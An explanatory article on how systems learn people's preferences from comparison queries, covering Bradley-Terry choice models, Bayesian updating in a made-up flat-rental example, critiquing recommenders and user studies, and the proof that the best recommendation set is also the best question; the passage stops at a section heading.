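# Exploring and exploiting when an AI system learns preferences by asking for comparisons

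## How a system learns preferences from comparisons

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person wants so that a computer system can recommend something or act on the person's behalf. It matters to online shops that suggest products and to AI companies that train chatbots to answer in ways people like. Its central component is a preference model, a function that scores options by how much a person or group will probably like them. Many recommender systems build this model passively, from what people buy or watch. Others ask questions, often comparison queries, which show two or more options and ask which one the person prefers.

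A system that asks for comparisons must decide which options to show. It can show the option its model scores highest, or a different one, in case the person's choice shows that the model is wrong. These aims can conflict, and how much they do depends on how the system stores what it has learned and how it uses each answer to improve its recommendations.

### Why ask for comparisons

One reason for a system to ask for comparisons is that people find it hard to describe their wishes in full. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, note that users struggle to put precise numbers on their preferences, and that the precision of a complete assessment is often not worth the effort. People also leave out what matters. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*,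 describe two people who ask an AI assistant how to treat lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and treatment protocols, a patient with no medical background wants simple advice, and neither of them says so. In the tasks that Bose and colleagues used for testing, answers could vary along 20 to 30 criteria, such as level of detail or use of analogies, and the average simulated user cared about two to four of them. Comparisons also suit written answers because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) mention in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can often judge between two candidate answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one.

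The more serious alternative to comparisons is to show one option at a time and ask for a score out of ten. But these scores have no fixed meaning. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), raters need careful training before they use a scale in the same way, and even then the scale varies between people, and within one person from one day to another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgements of short video clips. They chose comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether the format affected learning, using a program that knew the true scores in place of a person. On the robot tasks, models that learned from comparisons did much better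 than models that learned from the scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. Comparisons can also be quicker. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, people finished a page of comparisons about six seconds sooner than a page of ratings.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be cheaper to collect than a comparison, and that a few ratings quickly show roughly how good an item is. A comparison's usefulness depends on which pair is compared. Twenty items make 190 possible pairs, and even a clear result between the two worst reveals almost nothing about which is best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore use ratings early on, to separate good items from bad, and comparisons later, to rank the good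 ones.

A bare choice also leaves out how strong the preference is. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users found comparisons with an "about equal" button slightly easier than a scale for marking the strength of their preference, but the scale gave better results overall. The format can also change which answer people prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored language models' answers one at a time and then in pairs; over 500 comparisons, the two methods ranked the answers differently 58% of the time. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers side by side. This is a problem for both ratings and comparisons, since nobody knows which ranking is right. The practical case for comparisons is that most people can answer them without training and the answers need no common scale.

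### The loop, and a choice of flat

Viappiani and Boutilier describe a loop that most elicitation systems follow in some form. The system starts with a belief state, a record of what the person might want and how likely each possibility is. It shows the person some options and updates the belief state based on their choice. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition, then recommends the option that looks best.

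In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a system must recommend one of four flats to a person of type 1, 2 or 3. It does not know the person's type, but it gives the types probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows what each flat is worth to each type.

| Flat | Value to type 1 (probability 0.5) | Value to type 2 (probability 0.3) | Value to type 3 (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
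|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5.6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4.6 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.6 |

The last column gives each flat's expected score, which is the sum of its values for each type, weighted by the probability of that type. For flat A, this is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.6. A is the current best option because it has the highest expected score under the model as it stands. The system would recommend A if it had to choose a flat without asking anything.

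Suppose the system first asks the person to choose between B and D, and that people answer without error. Types 1 and 2 would pick B, and type 3 would pick D. The system updates with Bayes' rule by multiplying each type's probability by the chance that a person of that type would give the observed answer, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the person picks B, the probability of type 3 falls to 0, and the probabilities of types 1 and 2 rise to 0.625 and 0.375. Flat A is still the best choice, now with an expected value of 7.75. If the person picks D, only type 3 remains, and the system switches its recommendation to D, which is worth 10 to that person.

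The loop needs a stopping rule. Viappiani and Boutilier mention two kinds. The system can stop once the remaining uncertainty about its recommendation falls below a threshold, or the person can end the exchange by accepting an option. In an online shop the person may leave at any moment, so the options on the screen should already be good.

### From scores to choices

Real people make mistakes, and when two options are close they may choose one today and the other tomorrow. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option x a score s(x) and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

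P(person prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

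To learn the scores, the system looks for those that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. As Liu and colleagues explain, this can recover only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. For the person looking for a flat, the answers can show that A is better than C, and even by how much, but not whether either is good enough to rent.

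The formula also makes a single answer weaker evidence. Suppose one point in the table counts as one unit of score. A type 2 person values B one point above D, so they pick B only 73% of the time. If the person picks D, the answer no longer establishes that they are type 3. Bayes' rule gives type 3 a probability of about 0.71 and type 2 a probability of about 0.29, so the expected value of D is 7.7 instead of 10. The system still recommends D, but further questions are now more useful.

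When one option is much better than the other, the formula gives almost no chance of error, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the person makes the expected choice at most 95% of the time, even for the most lopsided pair.

### Ways of holding beliefs

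A realistic system has to cover far more possibilities than three types of tenant, so it usually describes each option by its attributes. The score of a flat might be a weighted sum of its size, rent and commute length, and the belief state is then a probability distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule rarely gives a simple formula for updating this distribution, so many systems approximate the update. *GUIDE* (2026), a decision-support system for problems such as choosing an investment portfolio, uses a particle filter, which keeps a large collection of candidate preferences and gives more weight to those that fit each new answer.

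The starting probabilities can come from other people's preferences. Bose and colleagues built a system that first learns from complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often like worked examples too. An answer about one criterion then changes the system's predictions for criteria it never asks about. The system asks about criteria directly instead of using comparisons, but the updating works the same way. With simulated users, its final answers matched their preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

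Comparisons create links of this kind without any data from other people. Goldberger and Rudi give an example with four items, here renamed P, Q, R and S. A person has preferred P to Q and R to S. If the person now prefers Q to R, the estimate for Q rises, which raises the estimate for P, and the estimate for R falls, which lowers the estimate for S. The system has learned that the person probably prefers P to S, though neither was in the last question.

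Some systems don't use probabilities and only keep track of which preferences are still possible. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), each choice rules out every utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each option) that would have led to the other choice. The method assumes error-free answers, since one wrong answer could permanently rule out the true function. Without probabilities there is no expected value, so the system needs another way to pick a recommendation. Viappiani and Boutilier use regret, the difference in value between the option chosen and the best one available, and recommend the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. In the flats example, the worst possible regret for flat A is 8 points, which occurs if the person is type 3, because D is worth 10 to that person and A only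 2. The worst for flat C is also 8 points, which occurs if the person is type 1. This rule therefore rates A and C equally, whereas the expected values in the table put A two points ahead of C.

Neural networks have too many adjustable parameters for either approach to work exactly. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task with slightly different data. Christiano and colleagues trained three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons collected so far, and averaged their scores. Where the three predict different choices, the comparisons so far are not enough to determine which prediction is right. This disagreement is a rough measure of reward uncertainty, the uncertainty in the system's scores that more answers could reduce. Christiano and colleagues call their use of it "a crude approximation".

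### Comparisons in the training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to chatbots. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to fit a preference model, called a reward model. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this at OpenAI with a team of 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of about 33,000 prompts. Their labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Such a reward model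 learns the preferences of a particular group, and Ouyang and colleagues say that theirs mostly reflects their labellers and researchers, not any broader notion of human values. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how RLHF is now one of several training stages, including one that rewards models for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

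### Exploitation and exploration

A person or a system has to choose which options people see, whether those are flats or chatbot answers. Exploitation means choosing options to get good results according to the current model, while exploration means choosing them to learn something that could change the model. Researchers measure the benefit of a question by its value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the final recommendation. In reward model training, the corresponding practice is active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples people label so that it needs fewer labels.

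In the example, a system that exploits shows flat A. A system that explores might show D, even though D has the lowest expected value of the four, because anyone who prefers D to A must be of type 3, and A is a bad recommendation for that person. If people had to take whatever flat the system showed, they would lose 4 points on average by getting D, since A's expected value is 6.6 and D's is 2.6. The loss is smaller if the system shows D beside A, because a person who dislikes D can still take A. D is then a challenger, an alternative that the system shows next to its current best option to test the model.

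## What a preference model misses, and how a contrasting option reveals it

How much a challenger can correct depends on what is wrong with the model. Some faults show up in the model's own probabilities, so the system can look for a challenger that addresses them. The probabilities don't reveal a fault when the model assigns certainty to something false or cannot represent what the person wants.

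### Three gaps

The simplest kind of gap is uncertainty that the model already represents. In the flats example, the system can calculate a 50% chance that some other flat would suit the person better than A. It can also identify which flats those might be and ask about them.

A model can also be confidently wrong about an option that the system never shows. Suppose a type 3 person chooses between B and D and presses B by mistake. A system that assumes error-free answers rules out type 3, as before, and the expected value of D falls from 2.6 to 0.75. A system that exploits will then never show D, the flat this person wants most. Showing it wouldn't help either, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

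The error is easier to undo if the system assumes that every answer has a 5% chance of being a slip. Type 3 then keeps a probability of about 0.01 after the mistake. If the person later picks D over A, that answer cancels the mistaken one and returns the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A second choice of D over A raises type 3 to about 0.83, and D becomes the recommendation. But the person can make these choices only if the system shows D.

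The hardest preferences to detect are those the model cannot represent. Imagine a fifth flat, G, which allows pets. None of the three types has a pet, and each values G at 0. The user has a dog and values G at 10. Under the model, G has an expected value of 0 whatever the probabilities of the types, so no answer about the other flats can raise it. The model also has no uncertainty about G, because all three types give it the same value. An ensemble has the same weakness if none of its members receives information about pets.

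### How exploitation keeps the gaps hidden

Suppose the person is type 2 and the system shows only flat A, which is worth 4 to them. C is worth 10, but they haven't seen it, so they may well accept A. The system then records a success, although the person has lost 6 points. Nothing prompts it to look further, and if it counts the acceptance as evidence that the person likes A, it may become more confident that they are type 1, the type that values A most.

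Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, describe the same problem in a search for a laptop. A shopper asks for a low price and a long battery life, and the best matches are all standard models that weigh about 3 kilograms. Because the results all weigh about the same, the shopper may never think to ask for something lighter. They may stop searching because they can't see how another request would improve the results.

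A longer list of good matches solves part of the problem. Pu and Chen (2008), in *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, give a formula for how long the list has to be. If a person has stated d preferences, and the system's measure of each may be off by a fraction ε in either direction, the list is sure to contain the person's favourite once it has t options, where

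t = ((1 + ε) / (1 − ε))^d

With five preferences and errors of up to 20%, eight options are enough, no matter how large the catalogue is. With ten preferences, the list needs 58 options. But the formula covers only errors in preferences the person has already stated, so a longer list of heavy laptops still gives the shopper no reason to mention weight.

The flats example has the same limitation. Flats A and B have the highest expected values, but every type values B one point below A. If people answer without error, they all choose A, and the system learns nothing.

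Showing A beside C works better. A type 1 person picks A, and a type 2 person picks C. A type 3 person also picks C, which is worth 3 to them, while A is worth 2. If the person picks C, the system can rule out type 1, and the probabilities of types 2 and 3 rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The system then recommends C, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, while A's expected value falls to 3.2. The type 2 person who would have accepted a flat worth 4 now gets one worth 10. A type 3 person would still prefer D, which the system could find out by showing C beside D next.

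### Ways to choose a challenger

C is a good challenger for A because it would be the best flat for a different plausible user. To find such a challenger, the system looks up the best flat for each type that still has some probability. This is belief-based diversity, since the options differ in which type of person would want them. With attribute-based diversity, the system ignores the types and looks for an option whose features, such as location, size or age, are unlike those of the current best. The system can also pick a challenger at random.

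These methods can give very different results. Suppose B is a converted warehouse across town from A, and C is next door to A and looks much like it. An attribute-based method would choose B, although the model already predicts that everyone prefers A. A belief-based method would choose C, because type 2 people care a lot about some small difference between C and A. The belief-based method is clearly better for reducing uncertainty that the model represents.

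Flat G reverses that ranking. A method that chooses challengers from the model's beliefs never picks G, because G is not the best flat for any of the three types. An attribute-based method can pick it if the listings record whether a flat allows pets, or if G is unusual in some other way. A random method can pick it too, but the odds depend on the size of the catalogue. With five flats, G has a one in four chance of being the challenger to A each time. With 200 flats, ten different random challengers would include G about 5% of the time.

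Even when the person sees G beside A and picks G, the system may learn nothing or the wrong thing. If it assumes error-free answers, no type could have made this choice, so Bayes' rule gives no result. If it allows a 5% chance of a slip, the choice is equally unlikely for every type, so the probabilities don't change. The Bradley-Terry model, on the same scale as before, gives a worse result. Type 3 people value A least, so they are the most likely to pass it over for a flat the model treats as worth nothing. The probability of type 3 rises to about 0.81, and the system recommends D, with an expected value of 8.5, even though the person wanted a flat for their dog.

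A contrasting option can show that the model is missing something, but the choice alone doesn't identify what. To find out, either the person has to be able to give a reason, or the designers have to notice that the model keeps failing to predict people's choices.

### Critiques and adaptive selection

Recommender systems that accept critiques let people give such reasons. According to Pu and Chen, people often discover a preference only when an option violates it. A traveller may not think to say where they want to change planes until the system suggests an airport they dislike. In the FindMe systems of the 1990s, the user saw the product that best matched their query and asked for changes, such as a similar flat with a better ambience. Later systems also offered compound critiques, which ask for several changes at once, such as a camera from another maker with less zoom but more storage.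 Pu and Chen cite a study in which the number of rounds fell from 29 to 6 when people used compound critiques more often.

Critiques work poorly if the system doesn't keep them. Viappiani and colleagues show this with seven listings for a student who initially asks only for a low rent. She also wants an unfurnished place less than 10 minutes from the university, but hasn't mentioned either preference. Listing 4 would suit her best.

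| Listing | Rent | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| 3 | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| 4 | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| 5 | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| 6 | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| 7 | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

The system starts with listing 1, the cheapest. A system without a memory picks the listing most similar to the current one that satisfies the latest critique. The student asks for something unfurnished and gets listing 3. She asks for a shorter journey and gets listing 7, then asks for something cheaper and gets listing 3 again. She can repeat the last two requests forever without seeing listing 4. A system that adds each critique to a preference model reaches listing 4 in two steps, moving to listing 3 when she asks for an unfurnished place and to listing 4 when she asks for a shorter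 journey.

Some systems ask only which of several products comes closest to what the person wants, so they need a way to tell when the search has stalled. *Adaptive Selection* (McGinty and Smyth, 2006) applies a method of the same name to both critiques and simple choices. The system keeps the person's last choice on the screen among the new suggestions. If they prefer one of the new products, the search is making progress, and the system looks for more like it. If they pick the old one again, none of the new products was an improvement, so the system makes the next round more varied.

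The change comes from a weight α in the score that decides which products to show:

score = α × match to current preferences + (1 − α) × difference from products already picked for the screen

In a made-up example, one product has a match of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1, and another has a match of 0.6 and a difference of 0.8. When α is 0.75, the close match wins by 0.70 to 0.65. When α drops to 0.5, the unusual product wins by 0.70 to 0.50. Pu and Chen report that, with simulated users, adaptive selection shortened the search by up to 76% compared with a system that always showed the closest matches. The method measures difference by product attributes, so it could suggest flat G even if the preference model includes no type of person who wants it.

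Kelly and Bridge, in *Enhancing the diversity of conversational collaborative recommendations*, found a similar benefit in a system that had no product descriptions and relied on data about other users. Diverse recommendations led people to their target items in many fewer rounds. But Rana and Bridge (2020), in *Navigation-by-Preference*, note that most systems of this kind had been tested only offline, without live users. Their own film recommender chooses films that resemble the user's last choice but not each other. They compared 60 versions of it in simulation, and the best one used the person's long-term tastes, their earlier choices in the session and the films they had passed over. It also did best in a trial with real users, who needed less effort to find a film. Their comparisons mainly tested how much feedback to use, so they are weak evidence for diversity itself.

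### Suggestions that look ahead

A contrasting option isn't always useful. In the student's case, listing 5 differs most from listing 1 because it is an unfurnished apartment much further away. But listing 3 is also an unfurnished apartment, and it is cheaper than listing 5. Listing 6 is the closest to the university, but it is furnished and costs 300 francs more than listing 1. A student who saw it might conclude that she couldn't afford to live near the university. Pu and Chen similarly argue that a camera with four times the usual resolution, but also four times the weight and price, may discourage people from asking for better resolution at all.

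Viappiani and colleagues therefore propose the look-ahead principle. The system should suggest an option that ranks below the best under the preferences stated so far but has a good chance of becoming the best if the person states one more. The system estimates that chance for each attribute the person hasn't mentioned. It multiplies the probability that they care about the attribute by the probability that this preference would put the option ahead of everything that currently beats it.

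Listings 1 and 2 beat listing 4 on rent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the student cares about each of the other attributes. If she has a preference about furniture, there is a 50% chance that it favours listing 4, because both cheaper places are furnished. The paper uses 50% for the type of accommodation too. For the journey, listing 4 is 12 minutes closer than its nearest cheaper rival, out of a range of 30 minutes, and half of possible preferences are for a shorter journey, which gives 20%. The chance that at least one of these preferences would lift listing 4 to the top is

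1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.494

Listing 3 scores 0.451, listing 2 scores 0.125 and listing 6 scores 0.025. Listings 5 and 7 score 0. The system would suggest listing 4, which is what the student wants.

The researchers compared this probabilistic method with several others, using simulated people who had nine preferences about nine attributes. The simpler counting method suggests the options that the fewest others currently beat. The diverse method takes the 20 best matches and picks the five most different from each other. The table shows the share of preferences each method found in an invented catalogue.

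| How the system chose suggestions | Preferences found, 50 options | Preferences found, 200 options |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 5% |
| Extreme values | 50% | 22% |
| Diverse | 56% | 54% |
| Counting | 89% | 86% |
| Probabilistic | 94% | 91% |

Random suggestions did much worse in the larger catalogue, as expected from the odds of finding flat G. But the test favoured the look-ahead methods because the simulated people behaved as those methods assume, stating a preference whenever they saw an option that would be the best once that preference was taken into account. The differences were also smaller with 160 real student listings, where the diverse method did about as well as counting. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings warn in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions* that the probabilistic method makes the most assumptions about people and is likely to do worse when those assumptions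 are wrong.

Looking ahead also works only for attributes that the catalogue records. It can find an unstated preference about furniture because the catalogue records which places are furnished. The attributes that Viappiani and colleagues list for their housing website include rent, bathroom, kitchen and public transport, but not whether a place allows pets, so their method could have suggested a flat like G only for a reason other than pets.

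### Tests with people looking for housing

The researchers used the website, called FlatFinder, to test the suggestions on students who were looking for somewhere to live. One version showed the six listings that best matched the student's stated preferences. The other showed three of these and three suggestions chosen by the probabilistic method.

In the winter of 2004–2005, visitors to the public site received a version with suggestions or one without, and the researchers analysed the logs of 63 active users. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during their search, compared with 0.64 for the others. Both groups went through about three rounds, so the suggestions drew out more preferences without lengthening the search. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether people ended up with better housing.

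To measure that, the researchers recruited 40 students, most of them undergraduates, for a supervised study. Each student searched with both versions and then looked through all 100 listings in detail to decide which was best. The researchers counted a search as accurate if it led to that listing. One group searched first without suggestions and found their best listing 45% of the time, then 80% of the time with suggestions. The other group used the opposite order, and their accuracy fell from 72% with suggestions to 67% without.

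The most striking result is the rise from 45% to 80%, but it could come from practice, since the students were searching for the second time. The other group's accuracy did not improve on its second search, which is some evidence against this explanation. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45% and 72%, because neither group had yet seen the other version. The difference is large, but each group had only about 20 people. The students who started with suggestions also needed fewer rounds, an average of 4.05 compared with 5.60.

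It is less clear why the suggestions helped. Among students who missed their best listing the first time, 83% of those who stated more preferences in the second search then found it, compared with 45% of those who didn't. This fits the idea that suggestions work by drawing out hidden preferences. But when the researchers tested whether the extra preferences accounted for the gain in accuracy, the result was not statistically significant. They think the suggestions may have led people to state better preferences as well as more of them.

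Students also chose places that cost about 7% more when they had suggestions. The researchers treat this as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more for a place they like. But when someone asks for a low rent, the best matches are the cheapest places, so the suggestions will tend to be more expensive. The higher rents could partly reflect which places the students were shown. The students' own judgement of the best listing is stronger evidence, although it too may depend on preferences they formed while looking.

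### Varying the questions as well as the results

Many recommender systems add variety only when they choose which results to display. Parapar and Radlinski argue in *Diverse User Preference Elicitation with Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) that this is too late. A system that asks only about items it expects the person to like will mostly ask about popular ones. It then learns little about the person's less common tastes and keeps recommending popular items.

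Their system asks for ratings of single items and chooses each question in two steps. It first picks a topic, such as a film genre. For each topic, the system keeps a probability distribution over how much the person likes it, with a variance of 1/(k + 1) after k answers about that topic. It draws a random number from each distribution and picks the topic with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. Topics the person has rated highly often get the highest draw, but a topic with few answers sometimes does too, because its draws vary more. The system then asks about the item within the chosen topic that differs most from those the person has already rated.

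In this second step, two items count as different if different people rate them highly. This could help when a user wants something the system has no attribute for. If dog owners had rated flat G highly and other people had not, the ratings would set it apart even if no listing mentioned pets. The approach needs plenty of ratings, so it wouldn't work for a newly listed flat.

Parapar and Radlinski tested their diverse system on existing film ratings and Amazon product ratings. They set aside a fifth of each person's ratings for the test and let each method ask for up to 75 of the rest. They compared their system with a greedy one, which always asked about the item it would currently recommend. On the film data, the greedy system did best when they scored only the top 10 recommendations, but the diverse system was more accurate for most numbers of questions when they scored the top 100.

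Parapar and Radlinski argue that the standard test favours greedy questions, because popular items are common in the ratings set aside for it. They therefore also tested each method on the ratings it could have asked for but didn't. With these included, the diverse system beat the greedy one on every measure. One objection is that each method leaves different ratings over, and some may be easier to predict than others. They reply that their system couldn't have gained from easy, popular items, since it recommended less popular ones. This is reasonable, but the winner changed with the scoring method, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the gain in variety.

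Another comparison is harder to explain by popularity. Parapar and Radlinski built a version that picked topics as usual, then asked about the items the person was known to like most. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the answers in advance. This version still scored lower on accuracy than those that chose varied items within each topic, which suggests that asking about the items someone likes most can be a poor way to learn their preferences.

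Another experiment kept the greedy questions and made only the final recommendations more varied. This helped when the system had asked few questions, probably because a wider range of results was more likely to include something the person liked. After more questions, it reduced accuracy because the system had to go further down its ranking to find items that were different enough.

### The cost of unfamiliar options

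The people in these datasets had already rated every item the system asked about, so the experiment couldn't measure the effort of judging something unfamiliar, which matters in a real search. In the FlatFinder study, the suggestions took up three of the six places on the screen. Of the 40 students, 22 found the version with suggestions more productive, but 13 preferred the one with more of the best matches.

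Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler ran into these limits in *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, when they designed a film recommender that shows people two contrasting sets of films and asks which set they prefer. The contrasts come from patterns in other people's ratings, so the system needs no descriptions of the films. It uses sets because a person may not know a particular film, and people make errors when they compare items they don't know. People can also say they have no preference. Ratings data may contain up to 100 such patterns, but in early trials people could tell the sets apart well for only about five choices. After that, the same films came up again and the differences became harder to see. Loepp and colleagues also expected people to get bored or impatient with more questions.

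With these limits in place, the system had a significant advantage in 15 of 24 comparisons with three alternatives, including manual search and automatic recommendations. It did particularly well at finding films that suited people, reducing the effort they needed and making them feel in control.

The best time for an unusual option is usually early in the search. Pu and Chen recommend variety while people are still unsure what they want, and closer matches as they approach a decision. But a system can also lose new users most easily by asking about things they don't recognise. Parapar and Radlinski suggest a compromise, which they did not test. The first questions would cover many topics using a popular item from each, and later questions would use less familiar items.

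## When a good recommendation is also a good question

In 2010, Viappiani and Boutilier proved that when a system shows several options and the person picks one, the best set to recommend is, under certain conditions, also the best question to ask. In those conditions the system gives up no quality in order to learn, although advice about when to show people unusual options usually assumes that it must. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, summarized the proof under the subtitle "There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!" Their full account, published in 2020, gives more detail on people who make mistakes, where the result is weaker.

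### Two values for the same pair of flats

A system can show a pair of flats for two reasons. It may expect the person to take one of them, so the pair is a recommendation. Or it may treat the person's pick as an answer and then recommend any of the four flats, so the pair is a question. Viappiani and Boutilier define a value for each case.

The value of a set S as a recommendation is its expected utility of selection (EUS), the average value of whatever the person picks:

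EUS(S) = sum over each x in S of P(person picks x) × EU(x, given that they picked x)

EU is the expected value of an option. The value of the same set as a question is its expected posterior utility (EPU), the average value of the best recommendation the system can make after hearing the answer:

EPU(S) = sum over each x in S of P(person picks x) × highest EU of any available option, given that they picked x

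The value of information is the EPU minus the expected value of the current best option.

Suppose the system offers flats C and D, and people answer without error. Types 1 and 2 pick C, which has an expected value of 5 for that group, and type 3 picks D, which is worth 10. As a recommendation, the pair is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.0, which is less than the 6.6 from recommending A alone. As a question, the pair is worth 0.8 × 7.75 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.2, because the system can then recommend A to anyone who picks C, and A has an expected value of 7.75 for types 1 and 2.

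| Pair | Value as a recommendation (EUS) | Value as a question (EPU) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0 |
| A and C | 8.6 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| A and D | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| B and C | 8.1 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| B and D | 7.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| C and D | 6.0 | 8.2 | 1.6 |

As before, the system learns nothing from offering A and B. A and C is the best pair both as a recommendation and as a question. B and C is an equally good question but a worse recommendation, because type 1 people have to settle for B. So the best recommendation is always a best question, but the reverse is not always true.

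Comparing A and C also has a practical advantage, because whichever flat the person picks is the one the system would then recommend. The person can take it and leave, or carry on answering questions, and the system doesn't have to predict which they will do. With B and C, someone who picks B still has to wait for the system to suggest A.

### Why no other pair is a better question

The proof starts from the fact that a set of options is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used as a recommendation. After the person picks an option, the system can always recommend that same option, and it may be able to recommend a better one.

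The next step replaces each option in the set with the one the system would recommend if the person picked it. For the set of C and D, the system would recommend A if the person picked C, and would recommend D if the person picked D, so the new set is A and D.

Showing the new set is at least as good as asking the old question. If the system asks about C and D, it then chooses A or D for each person based on a single answer. If it shows A and D, people choose for themselves, and they know their own preferences better than the system does. In symbols, EUS(new set) ≥ EPU(old set).

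Now suppose some pair were a better question than the best recommendation. Replacing its options in this way would give a better recommendation than the best one, which is impossible.

Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the argument also applies to imaginary options, so a question about flats that don't exist can't beat the best question about real ones. The same limit applies to any question with two possible answers, because the answers lead to at most two recommendations, and the system could have asked the user to compare those two options instead.

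The best set doesn't always contain the current best option. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with four laptops, taken from earlier work by Price and Messinger. One is fast with a very short battery life, one is slow with a long battery life, and two are balanced. Half of the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about battery life. The balanced laptops have the highest expected values, 0.55 each against 0.525 for the extreme ones. But the two extreme laptops together are worth 1.0, because each customer gets what they want, while the two balanced ones together are worth 0.6. A system that always showed a balanced laptop and the best one to go with it would offer a set worth 0.8.

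The result rests on several assumptions:

- The person takes one option, and the set is worth as much to them as that option.
- They always pick the option they like best.
- Only the recommendation after the next answer matters.
- The question and the recommendation contain the same number of options.
- The person's true preferences are among those the system considers.
- Showing a poor option costs nothing.

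### When people pick the wrong option

Suppose people pick the wrong flat 5% of the time, however much better the other one is. A and C is still the best pair, worth 8.30 both as a recommendation and as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the result holds for this kind of error as long as the system is free to show fewer options than the limit. This condition is needed because an extra option gives people another chance to make a mistake. For example, A and B is now worth 6.55 as a recommendation, slightly less than A alone, since a few people take B by accident.

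The result is only approximately true under the Bradley-Terry model, where people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. If one point of value is one unit of score, as before, the two best pairs compare as follows.

| Pair | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| B and C | 8.05 | 8.57 |

Comparing B and C is now the better question. Type 3 people like C one point more than A but two points more than B, so they pick C 73% of the time beside A and 88% of the time beside B. Their answers about B and C are therefore more reliable. The trade-off has returned, but it is small. A system that showed B and C would give up about 0.5 points of recommendation value to gain 0.03 points of question value.

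Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the difference can never be large on this scale. When two options are far apart, people rarely choose wrongly, and when they are close, a wrong choice costs little. The expected loss from a mistake between two options that differ by z points is

z / (1 + e^z)

The average loss is largest when z is about 1.28, where people choose wrongly 22% of the time and lose 0.28 points on average. The best pair to recommend is therefore at most 0.28 points worse than the best question. For sets of three, the limit is 0.46. If choices are noisier, so that people need a larger difference in value to choose as accurately, the limit rises in proportion.

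A small loss in total value can still be a large share of the possible benefit of asking a question. In one of the paper's examples, the most valuable option is worth 1, and choices are so noisy that people would pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 only 73% of the time. The best pair to recommend has a value of information of 0.005, while the best question has one of 0.020. The difference of 0.015 is well within the limit, but a system that shows the best recommendation instead of the best question loses three-quarters of the possible benefit of asking. This loss matters less in practice than it may seem, because noise this strong makes every question nearly useless.

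### When showing an option has a cost

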